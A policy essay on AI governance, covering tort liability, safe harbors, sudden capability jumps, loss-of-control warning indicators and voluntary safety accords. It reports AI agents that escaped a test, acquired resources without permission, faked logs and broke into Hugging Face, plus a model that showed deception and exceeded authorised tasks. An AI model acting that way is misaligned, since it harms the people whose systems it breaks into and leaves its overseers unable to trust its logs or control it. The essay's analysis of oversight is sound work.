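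According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST's founder said the group sued because Hugging Face, the "obvious potential plaintiff", had not. He mentioned "structural reasons" for this. A company that hosts AI models may not want a long fight with a leading developer, especially over modest losses. If a victim doesn't sue for damages, no claim can succeed, however good the law is. Weil's remedy would give victims a much stronger reason to sue, but they could settle privately for less than the full award.

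### What Ball's safe harbor leaves open

Dean Ball's proposed safe harbor would leave most liability claims over a loss of control in place. In his April 2025 paper on private governance, Ball proposed letting developers opt in to certification by licensed private bodies, which would audit them every year. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims over other people's misuse of their models. If a customer used a model to commit fraud, for example, the victims could not sue the developer.

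The protection has several limits:

- It does not cover the developer's own use of its models. Ball's example is an internal model that escapes its secure environment and harms outsiders.
- It does not cover claims under statutes, such as consumer protection laws.
- A developer loses it by being reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body withdraws it for breaking the standards.
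- If the government revokes a private body's licence, every developer that body certified loses its protection. Ball included this rule to discourage companies from choosing a lax certifier.

Fifteen months before the Hugging Face breach, Ball discussed a model that escaped from an OpenAI test and began defrauding people online. He thought few would dispute that the company "could and likely should face tort liability for this". His comparison with electricity supports the same conclusion. A power company can be liable if its badly maintained lines start a fire, but not if a customer misuses the electricity, and a loss of control is much more like the fire.

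A statute would need to define misuse, because some cases would be harder to classify. If a customer gives a model a harmless goal and the model hacks into a bank, the customer has not misused it in any ordinary sense, so the victims should be able to sue the developer. But the developer might argue that the customer's instructions were careless enough to count as misuse.

Ball also suggested variations. Legislators could limit the protection to accidents below a certain size, such as $500 million of property damage. Or they could replace it with a presumption that a certified developer took reasonable care, and extend that presumption to all tort claims, including those over a loss of control. Victims could still try to rebut the presumption, but they would have to show that a certified developer had been careless, perhaps about a fault the certifier had also missed.

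Weil and Arnold consider safe harbors risky while nobody knows how well the required safety measures work, because a protected company has little reason to do more than the certificate requires. This is a good objection to the extended presumption, but it does not apply to loss of control under Ball's main proposal, because the company could still be held liable for that.

### Whether tort law can lead or only assist

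Ball wants tort law to play a smaller part in governing frontier development because he distrusts judges and juries on technical questions. Van der Merwe and colleagues value it more but still call its role "subsidiary". They want it to fill the gap until legislators adopt safety regulation and to support that regulation afterwards. If they had to choose one, they would probably choose regulation.

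They point out that a victim must connect the developer's conduct to the model's behaviour, and that behaviour to the injury. Someone whose bank login is stolen may never learn that an AI system was involved. Weil and Arnold reply that harm from AI, unlike harm from climate change, will usually be traceable to a particular system. The Hugging Face breach lends some support to both views. OpenAI did identify its agents, but Hugging Face had detected the intrusion without knowing whose agents they were. A victim would find it much harder to trace the harm if the developer had kept poor records or said nothing.

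Lawsuits are also slow. A claim can take several years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and most cases settle before a judge can set a precedent. Weil and Arnold reply that part of the delay is an advantage, because a court decides after the harm, when it knows more than a legislator could have known beforehand. The prospect of a long and expensive case can also influence a company today, but this helps only if the company can roughly predict what a court will require. Developers may be guessing for years because there are so few precedents on general-purpose AI, while their models change every few months.

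Courts often judge reasonable care by what the rest of the industry does. This puts pressure on a developer that falls behind its rivals, but it does little if all of them rely on the same weak tests. Leading experts may not correct this, because many have close professional and social ties to the companies. But custom is only evidence of reasonable care, and a court can reject it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held a tugboat owner responsible for lacking working radios, although most of the trade had not adopted them. The judges could see that a radio would have warned the crews about a storm. A court would find it much harder to identify the missing precaution in a case of hidden misalignment.

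Negligence law can even discourage a company from looking for problems, since its own records may later help a plaintiff. The Lawfare article suggests that legislators could require companies to investigate and document risks, or replace negligence with strict liability for some risks. The state laws on safety frameworks already require a little investigation and documentation.

But strict liability would not help with overconfidence. The companies most eager to develop AI may also be those that most underestimate its dangers. In the earlier example, a company that thought the precaution cut the risk by only 0.01 points would value it at $15 million, a tenth of what it should. A safety rule applies whatever the company believes, which is a strong argument for regulation when a misaligned model has deceived its developer, provided that officials know which rule to write.

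In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) disagreed with the Lawfare piece about the role of tort law, arguing that liability deals directly with the central problem of frontier AI. He and Arnold later added that liability doesn't require officials to know the right precautions beforehand. That is an advantage for accidents a company can pay for. For larger accidents, Weil's approach depends on enough smaller ones happening first, victims suing, and courts awarding damages far beyond what they have usually allowed.

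## Dangerous capabilities that appear suddenly

Small accidents can warn people of a larger danger only if the danger grows slowly enough for the accidents to come first. A dangerous ability that appears between two assessments may leave no time for that. It can take people by surprise in three ways:

- A new model makes a jump and can do something its predecessor could not. The company's own tests should reveal this. Disclosure then passes the news on, in a public report if the company releases the model, or in a confidential summary up to three months later if it does not.
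- A model has an ability that nobody tested for. The company has nothing to disclose, and an auditor who checks whether it ran its planned tests will find that it did. An outside evaluator with different tests might discover the ability, or an employee might see it during ordinary work and raise the alarm. Otherwise the first sign may be an accident, followed by an incident report or a lawsuit.
- AI systems speed up AI research, so improvements arrive closer together. Testing a single model cannot show this. Somebody has to compare many models over time, and the state laws do not require companies to publish such a comparison. An embedded evaluator could make one, though researchers inside the company would probably notice the change of pace first.

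### Mythos and the governments' response

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not release to the public. The company's internal tests had shown that it could find hidden software flaws faster and on a larger scale than any existing tool or human effort, according to Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*. Anthropic gave a small group of vetted companies access for defensive work. It reported that the model had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities within weeks.

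The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested the model. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called the model a step up in a field where AI was already improving rapidly. Mythos Preview completed 73 per cent of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could do before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take a person about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts.

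UC Today noted that the model scored about the same as its rivals on easier, isolated tasks. But on the long attack it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. Modest progress on single steps can produce a sudden new ability. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, each with the same independent chance of success. At 90 per cent per step, a model finishes the whole attack about 3 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent it finishes 19 per cent of the time, and at 98 per cent more than half the time. A company that tested only single steps would record a small improvement and miss the model's new ability to finish the whole attack.

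Tests can also be too easy to show how capable a model is. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete, measured by how long the task would take a person. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview managed at least 16 hours. METR placed this at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks, so a much stronger model might have received a similar score.

Some people thought the alarm was exaggerated. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports their point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. That makes Mythos less exceptional, but it is not reassuring, because it means two companies had reached this level by mid-May. In November 2025 AISI had estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February it had cut its estimate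 of the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Both models then substantially exceeded that rate, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, though it was unclear whether they marked a new trend or a single jump.

Governments reacted within days. On 7 April the US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of large banks to make sure they were protecting their systems (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI*). The same month, Canada's banking regulator emailed a warning to banks' technology chiefs (Stanciuc, 2026, *Canada's banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*). In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that models specialised for cyberattacks were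 only months away (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'Act now'*).

Access to Mythos Preview was less orderly. *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve could not use the model for at least three months after it warned the banks. BanklessTimes' *Cybersecurity Leaders Urge Trump to Lift Anthropic Mythos AI Restrictions* (2026) reports that by June, security experts were asking the Trump administration to ease limits on the model.

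Voluntary disclosure worked fairly well in this episode, but officials depended on Anthropic to look for the danger, find it and tell people. Giving the model to outside companies probably counted as deployment under California's SB 53, so the law would have required a public report by then. But Anthropic's researchers had already been using the model since at least March.

### What OpenAI's loss figures show

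The best public evidence of faster progress comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers measure the result as loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. The model reads a passage and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gave the correct tokens the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then:

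loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Loss measures prediction error, so a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

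An unreleased OpenAI model has reached a loss of 0.732, according to 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026). At that loss, the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of about 48 per cent. Over a year, the earlier trend would raise that probability by about a fiftieth of its value, and the recent trend would raise it by about a sixth.

The steeper line covers less than a year, so it could be misleading. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI used only a small sample of code. He also notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem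 and applied two years of delayed research and spare computing power at once. If so, the recent rate should slow once the backlog is gone.

Even if the trend is real, it is little help in predicting particular dangers. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Developers can measure loss before they train the model to act as an agent, so a steep fall in loss is a good reason to test the model early and restrict what it can access. But loss does not show which abilities the model will have. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

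A steady loss doesn't guarantee safety either. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for general capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Loss also doesn't show whether a model is misaligned, what permissions it has or how well the company contains it.

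### How much of the acceleration is AI's own work

Falling loss would be more worrying if AI systems were causing it, because each improvement could then bring the next one sooner. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 working days of AI agents' time for every working day of their own, up from less than one before June. People still set the priorities, and over half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

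In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR found that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also found that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Outsiders cannot fully check these findings because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report.

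The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests instead that Anthropic may simply have benefited later than OpenAI from training models to reason. OpenAI's rate of progress doubled once, in 2024, when it introduced such models, and Anthropic's doubled once, in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* gives this some support, since three of its four measures show progress speeding up around the time reasoning models arrived, when AI agents were too weak to have done much of the research.

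If the explanation is a benefit that arrived late, progress would stay fast but steady, whereas AI-driven research could make it faster still. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) concluded that full automation of AI research was closer than he had thought. He still considered a runaway acceleration "far from inevitable", because a shortage of computing power for experiments might hold it back.

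### The evidence dilemma

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, says legislators face an evidence dilemma. AI changes so quickly that acting early may entrench policies that don't work, while acting late may leave society exposed to serious risks. Dean Ball, who advised on the report before he joined OpenAI, worries more about acting too early, while Paul Christiano's warning of a takeover within three years is about acting too late.

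SB 53 addresses this risk by gathering evidence first. Companies hold much of the expertise, so they design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies check the companies' claims, and legislators use what they learn to write better rules. Singer and colleagues consider this an essential first step but write that the act "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They want California to strengthen outside assessment, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement.

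This is a sensible way to deal with uncertainty if the evidence arrives before the danger. It also depends on someone doing the checking, which is the less developed half of the plan, since California requires no audits.

### How many models fit between two reports

Ball's estimates of the pace of AI progress let us test the timing. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, he wrote that new models came every six to nine months before reasoning models and every three to four months afterwards. In his cautious scenario for automated research, noticeably better models would come every one to two months.

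Suppose a large developer starts using model A internally on day 1, and its next quarterly summary reaches the state on day 91. That 90-day wait is the longest under the default schedule. For the table, suppose also that every month has 30 days and that each new model, like model A, goes straight into internal use.

| Time between models | Models newer than A in use by day 91 | Days on which they entered use |
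|---|---|---|
| 7½ months | None | The next arrives on day 226 |
| 3½ months | None | The next arrives on day 106 |
| 2 months | One | Day 61 |
| 1 month | Three | Days 31, 61 and 91 |

Quarterly reports suited the older pace because officials would hear about each model before its successor arrived. With a new model every month, they would first read about model A on the day its third successor went into use. The same report might also cover the first two successors, if the company had assessed them by then. But A would already have helped build them, so a fault officials noticed in A might have spread to them.

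The wait is sometimes shorter. A model that entered use halfway through the quarter would appear in a summary 45 days later, when one newer model would already have come out at the monthly pace. Yearly checks would fall much further behind, with 6 to 12 models released between one review of a safety framework and the next, or between two of the audits that Illinois will require. Even METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report, with its 14-week delay, would have been one to three models behind.

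Events in spring 2026 came close to this pace. About a month after the launch of Mythos Preview, AISI tested a newer version, which finished the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, up from three (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Ten attempts are too few to show that this was a real improvement, but the newer version also completed a second simulation that no earlier model had completed. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, 63 days after the first announcement, though Epoch AI found only a modest further gain on cyber benchmarks.

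The shorter deadlines for critical safety incidents would not close this gap. If a company discovers on day 3 that model A can take over a simulated corporate network, no incident has occurred, so the company can wait to report the finding in the summary.

### Reasons to expect more time

Optimists can reply that a sudden ability rarely has sudden effects. Anthropic expects AI research to keep accelerating, but it partly agrees, because when one stage of a process speeds up, the slower stages limit the overall speed. Its engineers now produce so much code with AI that human review has become a bottleneck. Kapoor and colleagues expect institutions to slow the effects of AI in much the same way.

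Whether such delays protect people depends on whether they slow attackers or defenders. After Mythos Preview, software flaws became easy to find, and repairing them became the bottleneck. An attacker with a similar model would not need to wait for the repairs, so in this case the delay slowed the defenders.

Another reply is that warning signs usually come first. AISI had tracked AI's cyber abilities since 2023, and its results showed that models were getting better at long attacks. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a study for the Institute for Security and Technology, also expects loss of control to emerge gradually. This is a good reason to invest in measurement but a weaker reason to delay deciding how to respond to the results, since the people who watched the trend most closely still underestimated it. OpenAI also had warning signs in May 2026, and they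 did not prevent the July breach.

The optimists' best reply is that rules written for past dangers may miss the next one. Mowshowitz points out that in OpenAI's figures, loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because nearly all the progress came from later stages of training. A 2023 rule that relied on pretraining loss would have missed that progress, and a 2025 rule that ignored pretraining would have missed the sharp fall in loss in 2026. This is a strong argument against tying the law to one technical measure, but a much weaker one against requiring companies to report any dangerous ability they find, whatever produced it.

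### Warning indicators and capability triggers

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for attacks. They propose seven indicators of loss of control:

- scheming
- manipulation of people
- deception
- actions to avoid shutdown or correction
- unauthorised acquisition of resources
- pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations
- gradual drift away from aligned behaviour

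They combine these into warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, the behaviours appear only in research or controlled tests. At level 3, several incidents in real use show a consistent pattern. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm, and at level 5 corrective measures no longer work.

A shared scale could help a company's engineers and a government office understand each other quickly. It would also bring together small incidents that look unimportant on their own. But the Hugging Face breach shows how hard the scale could be to apply. The agents escaped from a test, which suggests level 1. They also acquired resources without permission, faked parts of their logs and broke into a real company, which looks more like level 4. The lower levels depend on distinguishing research from real use, and internal deployment makes that distinction less clear.

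The indicators would also do little to detect a jump in ability, because they describe how a model behaves rather than how much it can do. All seven had already appeared somewhere by February 2026, so a single occurrence cannot serve as a warning. The levels would need to trigger specific actions, but Tkeshelashvili and colleagues left detailed measures for reducing the risk to later publications.

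Under a capability trigger, the developer sets a threshold in advance and takes on extra duties as soon as a test result crosses it. OpenAI did this voluntarily on 7 August 2026, when preliminary evidence suggested that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the critical level for cyber abilities in the company's safety framework. It moved work on Astra into more secure research environments without waiting for proof.

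OpenAI reports that the computing power it gave to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work it measured fell by 59.2 per cent over the following week. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the loss. So the trigger quickly put a possibly dangerous model behind stronger security, but it hardly slowed the research as a whole. That is a reasonable outcome if Astra was the only danger, but not if the danger lay in the pace of AI-run research, which some people propose to limit separately.

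Legislators could add a similar trigger to the state laws without writing a technical standard. A company would have to tell the state within, say, 72 hours when a model crossed a threshold in the company's own framework. In the calendar above, officials would learn of the day 3 discovery by day 6 instead of day 91. But the company would still choose the thresholds, and it might set them high or test less often to avoid crossing them. METR's doubt about whether Anthropic had already passed its own early-warning threshold shows that even a careful company may leave it unclear whether a threshold has been crossed. The duty to report should therefore begin when there is credible evidence of a crossing, as OpenAI's restrictions did, rather than when the company declares one.

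A trigger works only for abilities that someone has tested for, so outside evaluators would still need to try tests the company had not thought of. A trigger also would not show that models were crossing thresholds more and more often. Public reporting could show this, and OpenAI supports a law requiring it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. It admits that the easiest figures to collect, such as the amount of code its researchers write, are hard to interpret. Legislators could still require companies to publish the same few measures every month, because a consistent record would show a change of pace even if experts disagreed about the cause.

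## Developers who decline or break voluntary commitments

OpenAI restricted its Astra model in August 2026 under a rule it had written for itself, but it could have rewritten the rule instead. A developer can escape a safety commitment in four ways: by never signing up, leaving when the stakes rise, rewriting its promises, or breaking a plan that the law requires it to follow. The table shows what each tool can still do, using California's law as the model for the binding duties.

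| What the developer does | Disclosure | Private certification | Liability | Whistleblowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never opts in | Still compulsory for large developers | No effect, apart from Illinois's audits from 2028 | Applies in full | Safety staff can report a catastrophic danger |
| Leaves when the stakes rise | Still compulsory | The company loses its certificate and any safe harbor | Applies in full, but the company may discount it | Leaving is lawful, so staff can report only the danger |
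| Rewrites its promises | The company must publish the new version and its reasons | Auditors check the company against the new version | The old version may help a plaintiff | The change is lawful, so staff can report only the danger |
| Breaks a binding plan | The Attorney General can seek a penalty | An auditor may find the breach | The breach may help to show negligence | Safety staff can report the breach itself |

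### The White House Accord

The largest voluntary scheme so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's name for AI. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

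- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved.

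On paper, the accord deals with loss of control more directly than California's incident-reporting rule. It covers training as well as release, and unintended break-ins whether or not anyone is hurt. By the time the companies signed, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth break-in by its models.

Trump's AI safety accord with top tech firms is voluntary. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that it states no consequences for a company that ignores it. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called it "morally binding" and said about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". They add that the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had previously promised to. The text leaves open the possibility of turning the steps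 into law later.

The September text had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company should form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards in place. The companies will also "aim to" have a board committee review compliance by that January date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

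Stan notes that the auditors don't have to finish by any set date. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, and the public might learn nothing from the audit for a long time.

A company that hires nobody by 31 December faces no fine under the accord. It would, however, attract bad publicity and annoy officials. If Americans for Responsible Innovation is right that the administration has been blocking model releases on criteria it has not specified, the company might fear that officials would block its next one. That fear would give the accord some force, but officials would be using a power that no statute defines, which is close to what Dean Ball warned about.

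California law offers a more orderly way to enforce the promise. If a company commits to an outside auditor in its safety framework, it must keep that commitment until it publishes a change. If it falsely claims to have an auditor, the Attorney General might be able to sue it for making a misleading statement.

Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but says questions remain unanswered. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies can still define the scope of their own oversight. Wheeler's objection is more serious for the risk of losing control of AI, because weak controls could still pass an audit.

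Microsoft and Amazon chose not to sign the Trump AI accord, and nobody could compel them to. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed on the text. But Microsoft had already agreed to let the federal government test its models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). After the Hugging Face breach, it also joined Nvidia, SpaceX and dozens of other companies in a voluntary safety alliance.

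A company that refuses one scheme may well accept others, but it can choose the least burdensome ones. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen responded to the new alliance with a statement, *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can’t Work*, calling for mandatory testing, audits and incident reports, and for regulators who can remove dangerous systems.

### Leicht's opt-out argument

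A company that joins a scheme today may leave it later. In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, the policy writer Anton Leicht raises this problem with Ball's plan to offer a safe harbor in return for private certification. Leicht calls the plan a strong proposal and shares Ball's preference for a market-driven approach, but he worries that a company might leave if it believes it is about to deploy AI that will change the world.

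A company is drawn to certification because it fears being sued later. But if it expects its model to transform society before then, it may doubt that today's courts and penalties will still matter. Leicht asks why such a company would not opt out entirely. He accepts that these situations are a small share of plausible futures, but thinks they account for many of the ways AI could go badly wrong.

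A company's incentive to stay in a voluntary scheme could change over time. Suppose certification delays a new model by a month, which costs the company $2 billion in sales, while the safe harbor saves it $3 billion in expected lawsuit costs. The company stays. A year later, it believes that the first developer to build world-changing AI will gain $100 billion, and that a month's delay would cut its own chance of being first by five percentage points. That adds $5 billion to the expected cost of the delay, for a total of $7 billion. The company also thinks there is only a 50% chance that lawsuits will still matter, which reduces the value of the safe harbor to $1.5 billion, so it leaves.

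The company would leave even if it expected the courts to carry on as before, because $3 billion is still less than the cost of the delay. Leicht's argument therefore only requires a company to believe that the prize for being first is large enough, and not, as he assumes, that the law will stop mattering.

Ball's safe harbor does not cover a loss of control, so a company that worried only about lawsuits over such a loss would get no legal protection from joining or staying.

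Leicht thinks government is better placed to deal with such a company because it can be given the authority to step in before deployment, when private bodies would have little basis for confronting a developer. Government would therefore need its own experts, who would do much the same work as the private ones. He fears that politicians would see little reason to pay for them while private bodies handled the everyday questions, and that government would gradually lose its ability to intervene. American states have little of that ability so far, even New York with its new oversight office.

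A developer might also leave with the government's approval. Leicht expects officials to treat some models as strategic assets and exempt them from private checks, either to protect secrets or to avoid slowing them down. A company can more easily refuse a private auditor on security grounds than it can refuse a government inspector. The most powerful models might then be exempt from a system that still applied to weaker ones. US intelligence agencies already take part in testing new models, and the director of national intelligence chairs the task force behind the accord. Neither fact shows that officials have exempted anyone, and for now the same task force is pressing companies to hire outside auditors.

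### What could keep a company from leaving

The reply to Leicht is that a company that declines or breaks voluntary commitments would still face lawsuits and still need staff, customers and insurance.

A company can be held liable or investigated whether or not it has joined a voluntary scheme. The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, mainly over harm to children. After the Hugging Face breach, a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation, although state officials had decided that OpenAI did not have to report the breach. But demands without legal force may achieve little. Mission Local reports that members of Congress asked OpenAI for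 key records and got almost nothing.

Reputational pressure works faster than a lawsuit because researchers can resign the week a company abandons its auditor, and the company needs them until its model is built. Dario Amodei has described recruits choosing an employer for its safety practices, which suggests that this pressure is real. It will weaken if AI systems take over more of the research, because resignations will then do the company less harm.

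Customers could require certification in their contracts. A bank that has to satisfy its own regulators, for example, might refuse to use a model from an uncertified developer. This would give a company that depends on selling access to its models a strong incentive to get certified. It would do much less to discourage a company from running an uncertified model internally, where customers don't see it.

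An insurer could raise its price or withdraw cover as soon as a developer left a scheme. This answers Leicht better than a threat of damages does, because the developer would bear the cost immediately rather than in a transformed future. The insurer's threat would matter only if the developer needed the insurance, perhaps because lenders or the law required it.

These pressures are strongest while a company still depends on outsiders, and they work better on managers who doubt that their breakthrough will succeed. In the example above, a company that gave its breakthrough a one in ten chance of being worth $100 billion would value the month's head start at only $500 million, and would stay in the scheme. Leicht's argument is most convincing for a company whose leaders are nearly certain of success and whose best model is still secret.

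### Weakened promises to pause

Companies can stay in a voluntary scheme while weakening their commitments. Independent reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger limits. Some now made a pause depend on what their competitors did. The reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". According to KQED, the companies had meanwhile suggested in public that they were open to pausing.

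Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to weaken before governments had a durable replacement. The four companies that retreated also had the highest overall grades, from C+ for Anthropic to D+ for Meta. No company scored above D+ on existential safety, which concerns the most extreme risks.

The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, and its grades depend on the reviewers' judgement. The changes to companies' pledges are firmer evidence, because anyone can compare the old and new documents.

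Conditional promises are defensible because a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one, and an unconditional promise that nobody expects it to keep is worth little. But conditional promises can fail even if every company keeps its word. If four companies each agree to pause only if the other three do, all four could approach the danger limit while waiting for the others. The promises would work only if the companies could see how close their rivals were to the limit and had agreed who would move first.

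This retreat mildly supports Leicht's argument. The companies loosened their commitments as their models grew more powerful, and some cited competition as the reason. But they did not abandon safety work, and several later accepted outside evaluators.

SB 53 lets a large developer weaken a pledge as long as it publishes the change within 30 days, so outsiders can at least notice and object. But by the time the company publishes the change, it may already have done what the old pledge forbade.

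### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public test of SB 53's duty to follow a published plan came within weeks of the law taking effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February.

Altman said the model was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's safety framework. At that level, the framework called for safeguards meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them.

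OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with the model. Its tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy, but it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on substitute tests.

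The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so OpenAI could not be sure that the new one lacked the ability. It also argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

OpenAI could probably have complied with SB 53 by amending its framework first and publishing its reasons. If the Midas Project read the framework correctly, OpenAI instead relied on a new interpretation and broke its plan, but there was no breach if OpenAI's reading is correct. Either way, the disputed safeguards were the ones most relevant to a misaligned model, and OpenAI was interpreting the rule for a model it wanted to release.

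Nolan reported that penalties could reach millions of dollars if an investigation confirmed the allegations. The Attorney General's office told her it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. Such a response is normal for a prosecutor, but it leaves other developers without guidance on how strictly the state will interpret their plans.

At the August hearing on the Hugging Face breach, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." Her remark is evidence that the state knows little about compliance, not that violations are widespread.

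### The model that OpenAI held back

The best evidence that developers will hold back voluntarily came in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, showing more deception and more trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. No law required OpenAI to hold the model back for those reasons. The next day Altman told CNBC that the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model", as Rugaber and colleagues report.

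OpenAI made this decision to its own disadvantage in a close race, which is evidence against the view that competition always defeats voluntary standards. The decision also concerned misalignment, the hardest problem for outside auditors, which OpenAI found through its own tests.

OpenAI's decision to shelve the release is weaker evidence about Leicht's case. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*, so OpenAI gave up a month or so rather than a decisive lead. It also acted while state attorneys general were asking about the Hugging Face breach and the White House was about to host the signing of the accord. Nobody outside the company can tell how much its own standards influenced the decision and how much the pressure did. If pressure played a part, that supports the reply to Leicht, but it also means OpenAI might decide differently once attention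 moved elsewhere. A company that shelves a release can also keep using the model internally.

### Developers beyond a state's reach

Some developers can ignore both voluntary schemes and state law because they operate far from any official who might enforce them. The Future of Life Institute graded four companies based outside the United States. China's Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received D-, while China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. The American company xAI also failed, so carelessness is not limited to foreign developers.

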